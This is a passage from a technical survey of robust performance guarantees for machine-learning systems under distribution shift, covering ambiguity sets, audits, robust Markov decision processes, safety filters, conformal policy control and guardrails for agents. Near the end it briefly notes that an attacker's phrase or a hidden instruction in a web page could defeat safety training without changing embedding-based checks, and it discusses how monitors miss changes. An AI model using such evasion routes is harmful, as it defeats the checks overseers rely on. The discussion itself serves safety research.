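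A breakdown size is hard to interpret without knowing which type of shift it refers to. The next table gives the assistant's certified breakdown sizes when anything may shift, based on its bound of 0.59% at the tested share. The last column shows the size of a shift to 35% unusual requests on the same scales.

| Measure | Breakdown size if anything may shift | Size of a shift to 35% unusual requests |
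|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Chi-square | 0.014 | 0.69 |
| KL | 0.0049 | 0.23 |
| Total variation | 0.009 | 0.25 |

The assistant can withstand a KL divergence of 0.23 if only the share of unusual requests changes, but only 0.0049 if the whole shift can go into making failures more common. A developer who reported only 0.0049 would make the system look far more fragile than one who reported 35%, although both figures would be correct.

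The curve can also show the effect of one kind of change. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gradually weakened the link between one input and the outcome that a classifier predicted. Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell below its threshold once the link had weakened by about 0.35, while recall, the share of actual positives that the classifier finds, stayed stable. Simulating change along one path can reveal a weakness, but it doesn't find the worst case over a set.

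Estimating a breakdown size can be difficult when losses have no upper limit, a problem that yes-or-no failures do not have. Namkoong and colleagues prove that for losses with gamma-like tails, the error of any estimator shrinks more slowly than 1/√n once the threshold is high enough.

### Caution that grows with the shift

If a fixed system is safe but its bound is too high, the developer cannot use it. When the bound guides training or decisions, the system may instead be less accurate, as in Giguere's experiments, or decline to act.

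Cai, Jiang and Li (2024) give an example of the second kind in *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization*. Someone sees a signal z, chooses a number x between −1 and 1, and then pays c × x, where the price c is z plus random noise. The best choice is −1 when c is likely to be positive and 1 when it is likely to be negative. The cautious choice is 0, which makes the payment zero whatever the price.

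In deployment, the average of z rises by s, while c is still z plus the same noise. The sign of c becomes easier to predict, so a decision-maker who uses this relationship between c and z chooses 0 less often. A ball around the average values of c and z does not account for the relationship. To include the real shift, in which both averages rise together, the ball must also include shifts in which one rises and the other falls. This makes z an unreliable signal of c, and more so as the ball grows.

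Take standard deviations of 1 for both z and the noise, and a rule that minimises the 80% quantile of the cost. Without a shift, both approaches choose 0 in 60% of cases. When s is 2, the formulas in the paper give 12% for the approach that uses the structure and 95% for the ball. (The second formula seems to understate how far the link between z and c can move inside the ball, and correcting it gives more than 99%.)

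Assuming structure gives the better result in this comparison only if the assumption holds. Here the decision depends on the distribution of c given z, which covariate shift leaves unchanged, so the decision-maker does not need to know s. If the link between z and c changed in deployment, a decision-maker using the same rule would confidently make the wrong choices.

### When the radius is wrong

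Robust satisficing avoids choosing a radius. The user sets a target loss τ, somewhat above the lowest average loss achievable on the data, and the method looks for the decision with the smallest k such that

average loss under Q ≤ τ + k × (distance of Q from the data), for every distribution Q.

Robust satisficing allows the loss to exceed a target, but only in proportion to the distribution shift. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024) argue in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* that a target loss is easier to interpret than a radius and that distributionally robust optimisation can be too conservative.

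*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, August 2026) compares the two methods when the assumed size of the shift is wrong. For robust optimisation over a Wasserstein ball, the paper's upper bound on excess loss in deployment has two terms. The first is proportional to the distance between the deployment distribution and the ball, and is zero once the ball is large enough to contain that distribution. The second is the penalty for robustness, which keeps growing with the radius.

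They tested this on ten simulated stores that order stock before demand is known and can buy more later at an emergency price of 30 per unit. Demand would rise by 4, measured across all ten stores. Both methods received the correct direction of the change but various guesses at its size.

- When the guess was far too small, both methods generally beat one that ignored the shift, and satisficing had lower average costs than robust optimisation.
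- When the guess was too large and early orders cost 5 per unit, robust optimisation did much worse than either alternative. It had already bought enough stock to make emergency orders almost unnecessary, so further stock was mostly waste.
- When early orders cost 20 per unit, robust optimisation reacted more moderately to large guesses and could beat satisficing.

Neither method is better in general. In a separate inventory simulation where the size of the shift was known but its direction was not, robust optimisation did better overall, and satisficing did worse than ignoring the shift. These experiments measure average cost, so they can't show whether a promised limit would have held. If the limit has to hold, a radius that is too small is a more serious error than one that is too large. In the simulations in *Welfare at Risk*, Lambros and Melo (2026) found that a bound estimated on one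 population could be too optimistic for another, and that the robust version was valid once its radius matched the shift.

### What the alternatives give up

Robust satisficing bounds the loss under every distribution, but the bound grows with the shift and can exceed the tolerance. The delivery drone's average error had a limit of the same form, 40 cm plus 10 cm for each metre per second of shift in the wind. With a tolerance of 60 cm, this limit guarantees safety only for shifts of up to 2 m/s. Anyone who needs the tolerance to hold over a given set still has to state how large the set is.

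Another option is to minimise the worst-case *regret*, the difference between a system's loss and the lowest loss that any available system would have had under the same distribution. This avoids rejecting a system because of conditions that are hard for all of them. Suppose that between 5% and 25% of requests to the two invented assistants will be unusual. The first assistant's failure rate can reach 0.90%, which is 0.20 percentage points higher than the second's. The second's never exceeds 0.70%, but at a 5% share it is 0.28 percentage points higher than the first's. Minimising worst-case regret therefore selects the first assistant. If the tolerance is 0.8%, the first assistant can exceed it, although the second would have stayed within it.

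A developer who has a *prior*, a probability distribution over future mixes, can average the assistant's failure rate over it. Because the failure rate is linear in the share of unusual requests, its average depends only on the average share. If every share between 5% and 85% is equally likely, the average share is 45% and the average failure rate is 1.46%, within the original tolerance of 1.5%. However, the failure rate exceeds that tolerance at nearly half of the shares in that range.

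Limiting an average can still guarantee a bound at every group share if the average also penalises variation. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, limit the average squared distance between a model's rate of positive predictions and a target, over a prior on group shares. Because that rate is linear in the share, a small average distance limits its slope, and so its distance from the target at every share. They trained models on California income data and tested them on 11 other states. Their method's prediction rates stayed closest to the target but still varied somewhat, because the states differed in more than their group shares. On another income data set, the method lost more accuracy than its competitors when the fairness limit was strict.

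Tsang and Shehadeh propose a compromise that gives weight 1 − θ to the average loss on the data and θ to the worst case over a set. With θ = 0.5 and the original range of 5% to 30%, the failure rate calculated for the assistant is 0.76%, halfway between the average of 0.48% and the worst case of 1.04%. They show that this is equivalent to an ordinary worst case over a smaller set, here shares of unusual requests between 7.5% and 20%. If 30% of requests turn out to be unusual, the assistant's actual failure rate will be 1.04%, higher than the calculated 0.76%.

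## How can the set be chosen, and can the choice be checked?

The assistant's guarantee depends on its developer being right that at most 30% of future requests will be unusual. The 10,000 test results cannot show whether this is true, because their probability depends only on the test distribution P. They are equally likely whether next year's share of unusual requests is 12% or 60%. The developer has to justify the set with other evidence, or with rules that limit which cases the system handles.

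### Why covering sampling error is not enough

A radius set from the sample size covers only sampling error. *Ensemble Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimisation* (2026), for example, assumes that its Wasserstein ball contains the distribution that the data came from. This assumption does not extend to a distribution that might replace it later.

A million tests with the same observed share would narrow the earlier 99% interval for the share of unusual requests from 9.2–10.8% to 9.92–10.08%. If the share rises to 12% next year, it will fall outside both intervals, because a larger sample reduces sampling error but doesn't account for later changes in the share.

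*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) shows how two errors add up in the radius, one from a predictive model and one from approximating the model's output with a few scenarios. Future change needs its own term in that sum, like the shift term in Iutzeler and Mazoyer's radius. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) extends the range of radii it searches, because a maximum radius that shrinks to zero as the sample grows would eventually be too small to cover any error that persists.

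The same paper picks the radius by checking how often the promised limit covered the average loss in batches of data. It notes that covering the average loss does not mean the set contains the whole distribution. A limit can hold because the actual shift happened to be harmless for one system, so a developer who reuses the radius for another system has to repeat the check.

### What past shifts can support

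Records of earlier changes are the most direct evidence about future ones. Suppose the developer knows the share of unusual requests in each of the last 19 months, and the highest was 22%. If these months and the next are exchangeable, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest share, so next month's share exceeds 22% with probability at most 5%. Combined with a 95% confidence bound on the failure rate, this gives a guarantee that holds with at least 90% confidence. Reducing the 5% to 1% would take 99 months of records, more than eight years. The argument fails if the share is rising steadily, because each month would then exceed all the earlier ones.

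Comparing places as well as dates gives more data. *ShapShift* (2026) divides US census records into 255 combinations of state and year, which allow 32,385 pairwise comparisons. But all the records come from 2014 to 2018, when the US had no recession, so they are of little use for estimating how far incomes might move in one. Differences between places may also be a poor guide to change over time. In similar census data, *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* found that shifts between states were much more likely to be in the inputs, while shifts within a state over time were much more likely to be in the outcome.

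Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies from 65 sites in two large projects that repeated social science experiments. They tried to predict each site's result from another's by adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender and education. The resulting 95% prediction intervals contained the actual results less than 95% of the time, and sometimes did worse than intervals with no adjustment. People with the same recorded characteristics evidently responded differently at different sites.

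More encouragingly, Jin and colleagues also found that outcomes for given inputs usually changed less than the inputs did, when each change was measured in units of its own typical variation. Prediction intervals that used the change in inputs as a limit on the change in outcomes kept their coverage and were much shorter than worst-case intervals. This would let a developer use the measurable shift in inputs to set a radius for the unmeasurable shift in outcomes. Jin and colleagues limit the claim to settings like theirs, where every site tried to follow the same procedure and the differences came from many small accidents. They would not expect it to hold if one study recruited students and the next only middle-aged people.

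A developer with data from only one place and time can look for variation within it, as Cauchois and colleagues did for their image tests. They reason that future data might well differ from the present average as much as some parts of the present data do. They call the method "well-motivated, but still heuristic".

The radius can also vary with current conditions. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) presents a method that learns from past market data how much forecast error to allow for on a given day. In a portfolio experiment, the method reached high coverage with a smaller average radius than a method with a fixed radius. The paper also reports coverage separately for calm and volatile markets, which is a sensible check because good average coverage can hide failures when markets are most volatile.

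### When a new regime arrives

All these methods need history to contain changes like the one to come. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, examines what happens when it doesn't. The paper, published in June 2026, assumes that the world alternates between a calm regime and a crisis regime. Let π be the share of crisis cases in the training data, and p the probability that the next case comes from a crisis. For a model with error rates R₀ in calm periods and R₁ in crises,

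future error − training error = (p − π) × (R₁ − R₀).

This is the same formula as for the two invented assistants, with crises in place of unusual requests. The developer can reduce the second factor by making the model less sensitive to crises, but p depends on the world.

Poudel concludes that any valid certificate must cover the least favourable p that the developer cannot rule out, even if the future turns out to match the training data. This is because a guarantee must hold for every possibility that remains open. If the share of unusual requests could be anything up to 30%, no bound below 1.04% is valid, even if the share stays at 10%. The paper's proof does not fully support its formula for the minimum extra allowance, because the formula uses the largest difference that the regimes could make to any model in a class. A model that does equally well in both regimes needs no allowance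 for crises.

More data cannot remove this added error if all of it comes from calm periods. Poudel proves this with two imaginary worlds that are identical in calm periods. In a crisis, a new kind of case appears, and its correct answer is "yes" in one world and "no" in the other. The training data are the same in both worlds, so the learner can only guess. If the new cases make up 40% of a crisis and the probability of a crisis is 10%, they are 4% of future cases. In at least one of the worlds, the learner gets at least half of them wrong on average, which adds at least two percentage points to its error rate at any sample size.

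Poudel then tested how well the regime formula explains errors in predicting the daily direction of ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025. Each model was trained on eight years of data and tested on the next two. When the penalty was calculated from the actual share of crisis days in the two test years, it had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the change in error, partly because both quantities contain the change in the crisis share. When it was calculated from the training years alone, the correlation was 0.084, which is indistinguishable from zero. Crisis days were easy to recognise, but the number in the test years could not be predicted from the training years.

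### Limits that experts set and limits that the system enforces

Experts may know about possible changes that have never happened, but their reasons matter more than their confidence. Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients normally go without a scan, and a service contract limits scanner breakdowns to two days a month. If nobody gets a scan on those days, the monthly share rises to about 25%, which is a defensible upper limit. But the contract limits only the share, and the diagnostic tool's failure rate among patients without a scan could still change, as it could in the hospital with the busy scanner.

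A developer can make some assumptions true by design. If the assistant refuses every request with a photograph, photographs cannot cause failures among its answers. The assistant can also keep unusual requests to at most 30% of those it answers by refusing the excess. If 60 of every 100 incoming requests are unusual, it can answer the 40 routine ones and about 17 unusual ones, and must refuse the other 43. It should choose the 17 at random, because favouring some kinds of unusual request would change the distribution among the unusual requests it answers.

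Such a rule works only for conditions the system can recognise. If a tenth of the unusual requests look routine, the true share of unusual requests among those answered can reach 39% under the same rule, which is outside the assumed set. The refused requests also still need to be handled, and a human who handles them can make mistakes too.

Even without any distribution shift, meeting an accuracy requirement can mean refusing many cases. Priye and colleagues tested a gate that lets a skin-lesion classifier answer only when it seems reliable enough. The gate could certify all cases when 80% of the classifier's answers had to be correct, but only 52% of cases when the requirement was 90%.

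### What unlabelled deployment data can settle

Once the system receives real cases, perhaps in a trial where nobody acts on its output, the inputs can refute an assumption about how common a visible group is, even if the developer doesn't know the correct answers. For example, if 350 of the first 1,000 requests are unusual, a 95% lower bound on the share of unusual requests is about 32.5%, so the assumed maximum of 30% is wrong for that period. Unlabelled inputs can also supply the weights for weighted calibration, but only if the relationship between inputs and correct answers has stayed the same.

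A hypothetical screening tool shows why that condition matters. It diagnoses an illness in everyone who coughs and in nobody else. In testing, 10% of patients were ill, and 80% of ill patients coughed, compared with 20% of healthy ones, so 26% of all patients coughed. In deployment, that share rises to 38%.

| | Testing | Deployment under label shift | Deployment under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
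| Patients who cough | 26% | 38% | 38% |
| Patients who are ill | 10% | 30% | 13% |
| Error rate | 20% | 20% | 28% |

Under label shift, more people have the illness but its symptoms are unchanged. The inputs are identical under covariate shift, where more people cough but a cough indicates the illness as often as before, so no number of unlabelled patients can show which error rate is correct. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, without assumptions about the classifier, the developer can estimate accuracy in deployment only if the test data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine how correct answers depend on inputs. No single method can therefore work for every kind of shift.

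*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for lists of answers that must cover every diagnosis equally well. The proof uses two deployments with the same inputs, but an unusual type of patient gets a certain illness in only one of them. A method without deployment labels produces the same lists in both, so to be safe it has to list the illness for those patients, which makes their lists needlessly long in the deployment where they don't get it. Listing every diagnosis for every patient would always be valid, but it wouldn't help a doctor.

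These results rule out a universal method, but some methods can still be useful. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) trained income predictors on 2014 data from individual states and monitored them, without labels, on data from the other states over five years. The paper presents the results as good evidence that its detector works for natural shifts of this kind. An alarm from such a detector is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

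### A change that the inputs do not show

Priye and colleagues compared the two situations in the same September 2026 study. They used a gated classifier that sorts user requests by intent, and required 90% of its answers to be correct. In one set of scenarios, they raised the share of requests outside the classifier's scope. In another, they left the inputs unchanged and turned some confident, correct answers into errors.

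| Change in deployment | Response | Correct answers | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Keep the old gate | 75.3% | – |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight with exact weights | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight with estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% change in outcomes | Recalibrate with new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% change in outcomes | Recalibrate with new labels | – | None |

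Reweighting corrected for the change in label shares, but the gate then answered fewer than half of all requests. With estimated weights, the gate answered more requests but missed its target.

Reweighting could not correct for the change in outcomes, because every density ratio calculated from the inputs was 1. The rule suggested by Jin and colleagues' results would also fail here, since a visible shift of zero would give a radius of zero. New labels restored the target after a 5% change but reduced coverage by about half. After a 10% change, the gate could not certify any requests.

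Priye and colleagues also tested a monitor that obtained labels for 5% of traffic. It detected a 2.5% change in outcomes within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. A monitor this slow limits how long harm continues but does not prevent harm from answers given before the alarm.

### Auditing a fresh sample

The main alternative to assuming a set is to measure the failure rate on the cases that matter. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, published in July 2026, does this for the grid checks described earlier. The method has four steps for each operating decision.

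1. Score every possible outage with a quick approximation.
2. Choose a random sample of outages and run the full calculation on them.
3. Use the sample to find the highest score at which an upper confidence bound on the violation rate, among outages scoring no higher, is still within the budget.
4. Run the full calculation on every outage above that score, and skip the unsampled ones below it.

The outages form a fixed list, and the only randomness is in the choice of sample. The bound is therefore valid whatever produced the list, even a new controller that runs the network in an unfamiliar way. A bad approximation makes the operator check more outages but does not make the bound wrong. (The printed rule tests the smallest group of low-scoring outages first and stops if it fails. Unless many outages share the lowest score, that group is too small to pass, so a working version has to start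 with a larger one.)

At 90% confidence, the sample must include at least 15 outages from the group to be skipped for a 15% budget, 22 for 10% and 45 for 5%, even if none of them shows a violation. On the largest network, after a change of controller, 67.1% of the outages skipped using a threshold calibrated on historical data had violations, against a budget of 15%. With the audited method, the rate was 1.1%, and 47% of the full calculations were run. Across the three networks, the method avoided 29% to 75% of the full calculations. When a cost-cutting controller doubled the violation rate on another network, the method avoided only 16% of them, but the rate among skipped outages was 4.3%, still within the budget.

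The grid operator has the full list of outages before deciding, and a full calculation takes about 12 milliseconds on one of the networks. The assistant's developer has no comparable list and no fast check. People have to review the answers, and users have already acted on them by the time the review is finished. If reviewers check 610 randomly chosen answers from each week, four or fewer failures would show with 95% confidence that the week's failure rate was within the 1.5% tolerance. The assistant would pass about 83% of these audits at a true failure rate of 0.48%, but only about 1% at 1.88%, its rate when 60% of requests are unusual.

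An audit like this fails a system unless the evidence shows that it is safe. If a monitor instead raised an alarm only when the same 610 answers showed with 95% confidence that the rate was above 1.5%, it would catch the 1.88% rate in only about 18% of weeks. However, the audit's stricter rule also fails a safe assistant about one time in six.

| Method | Labels from deployment | When the result arrives | Harm if conditions change |
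|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed set | None | Before launch | Continues until somebody notices |
| Monitor with an alarm | A steady sample | After enough failures | All failures before the alarm |
| Weekly audit | 610 a week for the assistant | After the week's review | Failures until the review ends |
| Audit before acting | At least 15 skippable outages per decision, for a 15% budget | Before the decision | Violations among skipped cases, within the budget |

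### Combining a set with audits

A weekly audit certifies only the week it sampled. Applying the result to the next week still requires an assumption about change, but a much weaker one. If the share of unusual requests can rise by at most 5 percentage points in a week and nothing changes inside the groups, the failure rate rises by at most 0.14 points at the observed rates. The audit then has to show a rate below 1.36% instead of 1.5%. The original set, with its range of 5% to 30%, is needed only until the first audit.

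Repeated audits require stricter confidence levels. If the failure rate were always just above the tolerance, up to 5% of weekly audits would still pass, or about 2.6 a year. Keeping the chance of any wrong approval in 52 weeks below 5% requires about 99.9% confidence in each audit. This raises the minimum number of answers needed to pass, assuming no failures, from 199 to 460.

Auditing every group separately takes even more labels. By Han and colleagues' formula, a diagnostic tool with ten possible diagnoses needs at least 117 labelled deployment cases of each to set a usable threshold for 95% coverage with 95% confidence. If one diagnosis affects 1% of patients, finding 117 cases by random sampling means labelling about 11,700 patients. When an audit needs this many labels, they should serve more than one purpose. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution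 Shift* (2026) uses some of them to train a second model that predicts where the old classifier fails, then builds its prediction sets from both models.

Random audits often miss rare disasters. A type of request that makes up one in 10,000 requests has only about a 6% chance of appearing in a sample of 610, and a single catastrophic answer hardly changes a failure rate. The grid study suggests always running the full calculation for a short list of high-impact outages, whatever their scores. The assistant's developer could likewise send every request of a known dangerous type to a reviewer before the answer goes out.

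## Can the method cover agents and language models?

The assistant in the earlier examples answered separate requests, and no answer affected which request came next. An agent takes many actions in a row, and those actions partly determine the cases it encounters.

Suppose the assistant becomes an agent that edits software in small steps. From a normal state, 1% of its steps take it off track, for instance by breaking a file that it needs later. From an off-track state, 9% of its steps bring it back. In the long run it spends 1 / (1 + 9) = 10% of its steps off track. If a step fails with probability 0.2% in a normal state and 3% off track, the overall failure rate is again 0.48% per step. Now suppose that unfamiliar software doubles the chance of going off track to 2% and halves the chance of recovering to 4.5%. The share of off-track steps rises to 2 / 6.5 ≈ 31%, and the failure rate to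 1.06%. Two modest changes in how the agent's surroundings respond have tripled the share of difficult cases, even though nobody deliberately gave it harder tasks.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process* describes such a system by its states, its actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A *policy* is the rule that picks the actions. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the developer knows only that the transition probabilities belong to some set, and wants to know the worst a policy could do under any probabilities in that set.

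*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves that computing the worst case can be NP-hard even for a single fixed policy, so no known method can solve every large instance quickly. The proof starts from the old puzzle of whether a map of towns joined by one-way roads has a route that visits every town exactly once and returns to the start. Suppose a traveller earns a reward at each visit to the starting town, with later rewards worth less. The worst case is the set of road probabilities that makes the total reward lowest, given that the probabilities of the roads into each town must add up to 1, like those of the roads out of it. Under this rule, the average time between visits to the start is at most the number of towns. The total would be lowest if every return took exactly that long, which is possible only if the full route exists. Computing the worst case would therefore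 show whether there is such a route.

The extra rule links nature's choices in different towns. *Rectangularity* removes such links by assuming that nature can choose the transitions out of each state independently of its choices elsewhere. The developer can then work backwards, one step at a time. If V(n, s) is the worst probability of failing within n steps from state s, then

V(n, s) = max Σ P(s′ | s) × V(n − 1, s′), with the sum over all next states s′,

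where the maximum covers only the allowed transitions out of s. V is 1 in any failed state, and V(0, s) is 0 in every other state. Each step needs only a small optimisation for each state.

Working step by step can give a much better bound than treating each run as one case. Suppose a task has 100 steps and each has a 0.1% chance of failing, whatever happened before, so 9.5% of runs fail. If no event at any step becomes more than 1.2 times as likely in deployment, the failure rate rises to at most 0.12% per step and 11.3% per run. A developer who looked only at whole runs would have to multiply the 1.2 caps for all 100 steps. That would allow failed runs to become up to 1.2^100, or about 83 million, times as likely, so the bound on the failure rate would be 100%.

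But rectangularity also allows combinations of conditions that cannot happen. Suppose the delivery drone flies out and back, and each leg fails with probability 3% in a headwind and 1% in a tailwind. A steady wind that opposes one leg helps the other, so a round trip fails with probability 1 − 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 4.0%. A rectangular set allows a headwind on both legs, which gives 1 − 0.97² ≈ 5.9%. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, describe this conservatism as a known drawback. It is hard to avoid. Grand-Clément shows that rectangularity is in some sense the weakest assumption that preserves the convenient properties, and *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the equations behind the usual step-by-step algorithms are not available without it.

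### A safety filter for robots

A robot's developer may not need the worst case for every state. A *safety filter* is software that lets a fast but unverified controller run until continuing would be too risky, then switches to a cautious backup. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, May 2026) describes a filter that chooses when to switch and allows for errors in the assumed noise.

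At each moment, the filter considers several switching times and simulates many runs for each, with noise drawn from an assumed distribution. Every run gets a safety margin H, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle, which is negative if the run fails. The true noise distribution can be anywhere in a Wasserstein ball that limits how far any single sequence of noise moves to β. If the margin has Lipschitz constant L, such a move changes it by at most Lβ. A run that fails under the true noise therefore corresponds to a run with a margin of at most Lβ under the assumed noise, so

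worst-case Pr(H < 0) ≤ Pr(H ≤ Lβ) under the assumed noise.

The filter counts near misses as failures, computes an upper confidence bound on the combined rate, and picks the latest switching time whose bound is within the limit, so it doesn't have to search for the worst distribution. For 90% confidence across 50 switching times, each bound needs a confidence level of about 99.8%. If the robot is allowed a 10% chance of failure and the backup accounts for 5 percentage points of that, the filter accepts a switching time only if roughly 3% or fewer of 1,000 simulated runs are failures or near misses.

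The theorem requires a ball that contains the true noise, a valid L, and a backup controller that keeps the robot safe with a known probability once it has reached a safe region. Cherenson and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid two obstacles. In 100 trials per setting, the chosen switching time met the failure limit in 94% to 100% of trials, above the guaranteed 90%. They then ran the filter continuously in three simulations.

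| Simulation | Runs | Safe runs without this filter | Safe runs with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle avoiding obstacles | 25 | 28% (best of four earlier methods) | 96% |
| Racing car, noise based on recorded laps | 50 | 76% | 92% |
| F-16 jet in a narrow canyon | 50 | 40% | 88% |

For two of the earlier methods, the first row also counts a run as unsafe if the software found no solution. The filter took about 20 milliseconds per decision for the vehicle, and the racing car lost less than 2% of its speed.

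These are large improvements, but the theorem does not cover the last two rows, because Cherenson and colleagues designed those backup controllers by hand and did not verify them. Even with a verified backup, each certificate covers only one decision, so the chance of an error accumulates as the filter makes a new decision at every step. In another test with the vehicle, 3 of 25 runs were unsafe with a 5% failure limit per decision. With a 1% limit, the backup controlled the vehicle the whole time, and the vehicle never reached its goal. Cherenson and colleagues note that stricter limits at later steps could give a guarantee for the whole run, but would make the filter more conservative.

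### Limiting how far a new policy departs from a safe one

An agent's cases also change when its developer retrains it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, March 2026) points out that the developer knows this shift exactly. A policy assigns a probability to every action, so the developer can calculate how much more likely the new policy is to take each recorded action than the old one was. Weighted conformal prediction usually has to estimate such density ratios.

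The method needs an old policy π₀ that is already safe, meaning that its average loss is within the tolerance α. It limits the new policy π by taking

min( π(a), β × π₀(a) ) for every action a,

and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the old policy gives a certain risky answer 1% of the time and the new one 20%. With β = 3, the limit is 3%, which becomes 3.6% after rescaling. A very small β reproduces the old policy, and a very large one leaves the new policy unchanged.

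The method chooses β by starting at the safe end and raising it gradually. At each value, it reweights the old policy's data to estimate the average loss, adding an imaginary case with the largest possible loss. It stops when the estimate exceeds α and keeps the last value that passed. It searches in this direction because the loss need not rise steadily with β, so picking the largest of all passing values could select one that passed by luck.

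Prinster and colleagues prove that the resulting average loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × e,

where B is the largest possible loss and e is the average relative change in β when one case in the data replaces another. If α is 20%, B is 1 and e is 5%, the guarantee is 24%. The proof also assumes that the questions or situations the agent faces keep the same distribution. If users start asking about different things, the developer has to recalibrate or add an allowance for that shift. The exact weights take too long to compute, so the experiments use approximations that the theorem does not cover.

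In three data-selection tasks, the method kept the rate of rule violations at the 20% target while improving the model's predictions. In some cases the predictions were better than without the limit. In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated biological design task. Without a limit on the violation rate, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the design rules. Limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A 60% violation rate is acceptable when a violation only means a failed simulation, so this result is weak evidence about tasks where a violation injures someone.

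### When a robot should refuse to act

Some robot policies generate several candidate movements and execute the one that scores best, even if all of them are dangerous. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of refusing to act. It trains a predictor of unsafe movements and uses conformal calibration to set the predictor score above which the robot does not act. A violation means pressing on an object much harder than in expert demonstrations. In simulated pick-and-place tasks without refusals, 8.6% of executed movements were violations.

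The target was 5%. The robot's candidate movements included random noise, with a strength between 0.02 and 0.20 during calibration. The table gives median results over many random splits of the data.

| Condition | Violations among executed movements | Decisions executed |
|---|---|---|
| As calibrated | 2.7% | 78% |
| Higher temperature setting | 4.1% | 71% |
| Objects not used in calibration | 3.8% | 69% |
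| A different set of tasks | 4.4% | 72% |
| Noise strength of 0.25 | 8.7% | 84% |

Singh and colleagues report that the bound held under four shifts, but they give results for only three, plus the unshifted case. The bound failed when the noise left the calibrated range, and the median was already above 5% at a strength of 0.21. At 0.25, the robot also refused less often, although its movements had become more dangerous.

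Conformal calibration assumes no shift, so it does not guarantee the successes observed in the middle rows. The medians in those rows also don't show that the violation rate stayed within 5% in only 78% to 81% of the splits. This may be partly because the theorem limits the violation rate among executed movements, while the calibration rule limits violations as a share of all decisions, including refusals. If the robot executes 78% of decisions, a 5% share of all decisions allows a violation rate of 6.4% among executed decisions.

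The study also tested a warning sign that takes less computation, the disagreement between candidate movements. This disagreement had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of added noise but about zero with violations, so a measure that looks like uncertainty may contain no information about danger.

### Prompts, rare failures and distance

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill et al., 2024) applies upper confidence bounds to the choice of a language model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. A developer tests several candidates and keeps those whose bound on a chosen risk is low enough. The risk can be the average loss, a high percentile of the loss, or a difference between groups of users.

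An extension of the method handles covariate shift. The developer needs scored answers from the test distribution and a sample of deployment prompts, which can be unscored. The developer trains a classifier to tell the two sets of prompts apart and uses its output to estimate density ratios. The developer then uses these ratios to randomly discard test cases so that the rest resemble deployment, and adds a margin for errors in the ratios.

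Zollo and colleagues used scored data from 40,000 ordinary queries to bound the median toxicity score in deployment, where the data were about 39,000 queries that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The uncorrected bound of 0.00078 failed because it was below the observed median of 0.00083. The corrected bound of 0.01541 held but was nearly 19 times the observed median. The median is also easy to bound, because it does not depend on how toxic the answers above it are.

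A developer with no sample from deployment can sort prompts into groups and find the worst mix, as with the first assistant. The arithmetic is no harder for a language model, but bounding the rate of rare failures takes far more tests. If n test prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Certifying a rate of at most one in a million therefore takes about 3 million prompts, or about 30 million if any kind of failure could become ten times as common in deployment.

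Divergence balls give looser bounds as failures become rarer, so they are almost useless here. If a model fails on one prompt in a million, its worst failure rate over the earlier KL ball with radius log 1.2 is still about 2%. For catastrophic failures, the developer needs a cap on specific groups, or a reason why the dangerous prompts cannot become much more common.

The earlier problem that distance between texts is a poor guide to danger affects both Wasserstein balls and estimated weights. Zollo and colleagues' classifier takes each prompt as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises the text. If attackers discover a phrase that defeats the model's safety training but barely changes the embedding, the weights will barely change either. An agent's input also includes the web pages and files it reads, and a single hidden instruction in a long page could have the same effect.

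### The worst case over theories of the world

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, take the worst case over explanations of the data instead of over mixes of cases. They assume that one of several theories of how the world works is true. Before the agent acts, each theory gives a probability that the action will cause harm. Averaging these probabilities could allow a harmful action if the true theory is in the minority, so a *guardrail* blocks the action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives too high a probability of harm.

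Each theory i starts with a prior probability P(i), and Bayes' rule updates it as data arrive. To decide which theories are plausible, rank them by their updated probabilities. Keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction a of the total for itself and every theory ranked above it. Let i* be the true theory. The theorem states that if a < δ × P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every possible action,

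true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm among the kept theories.

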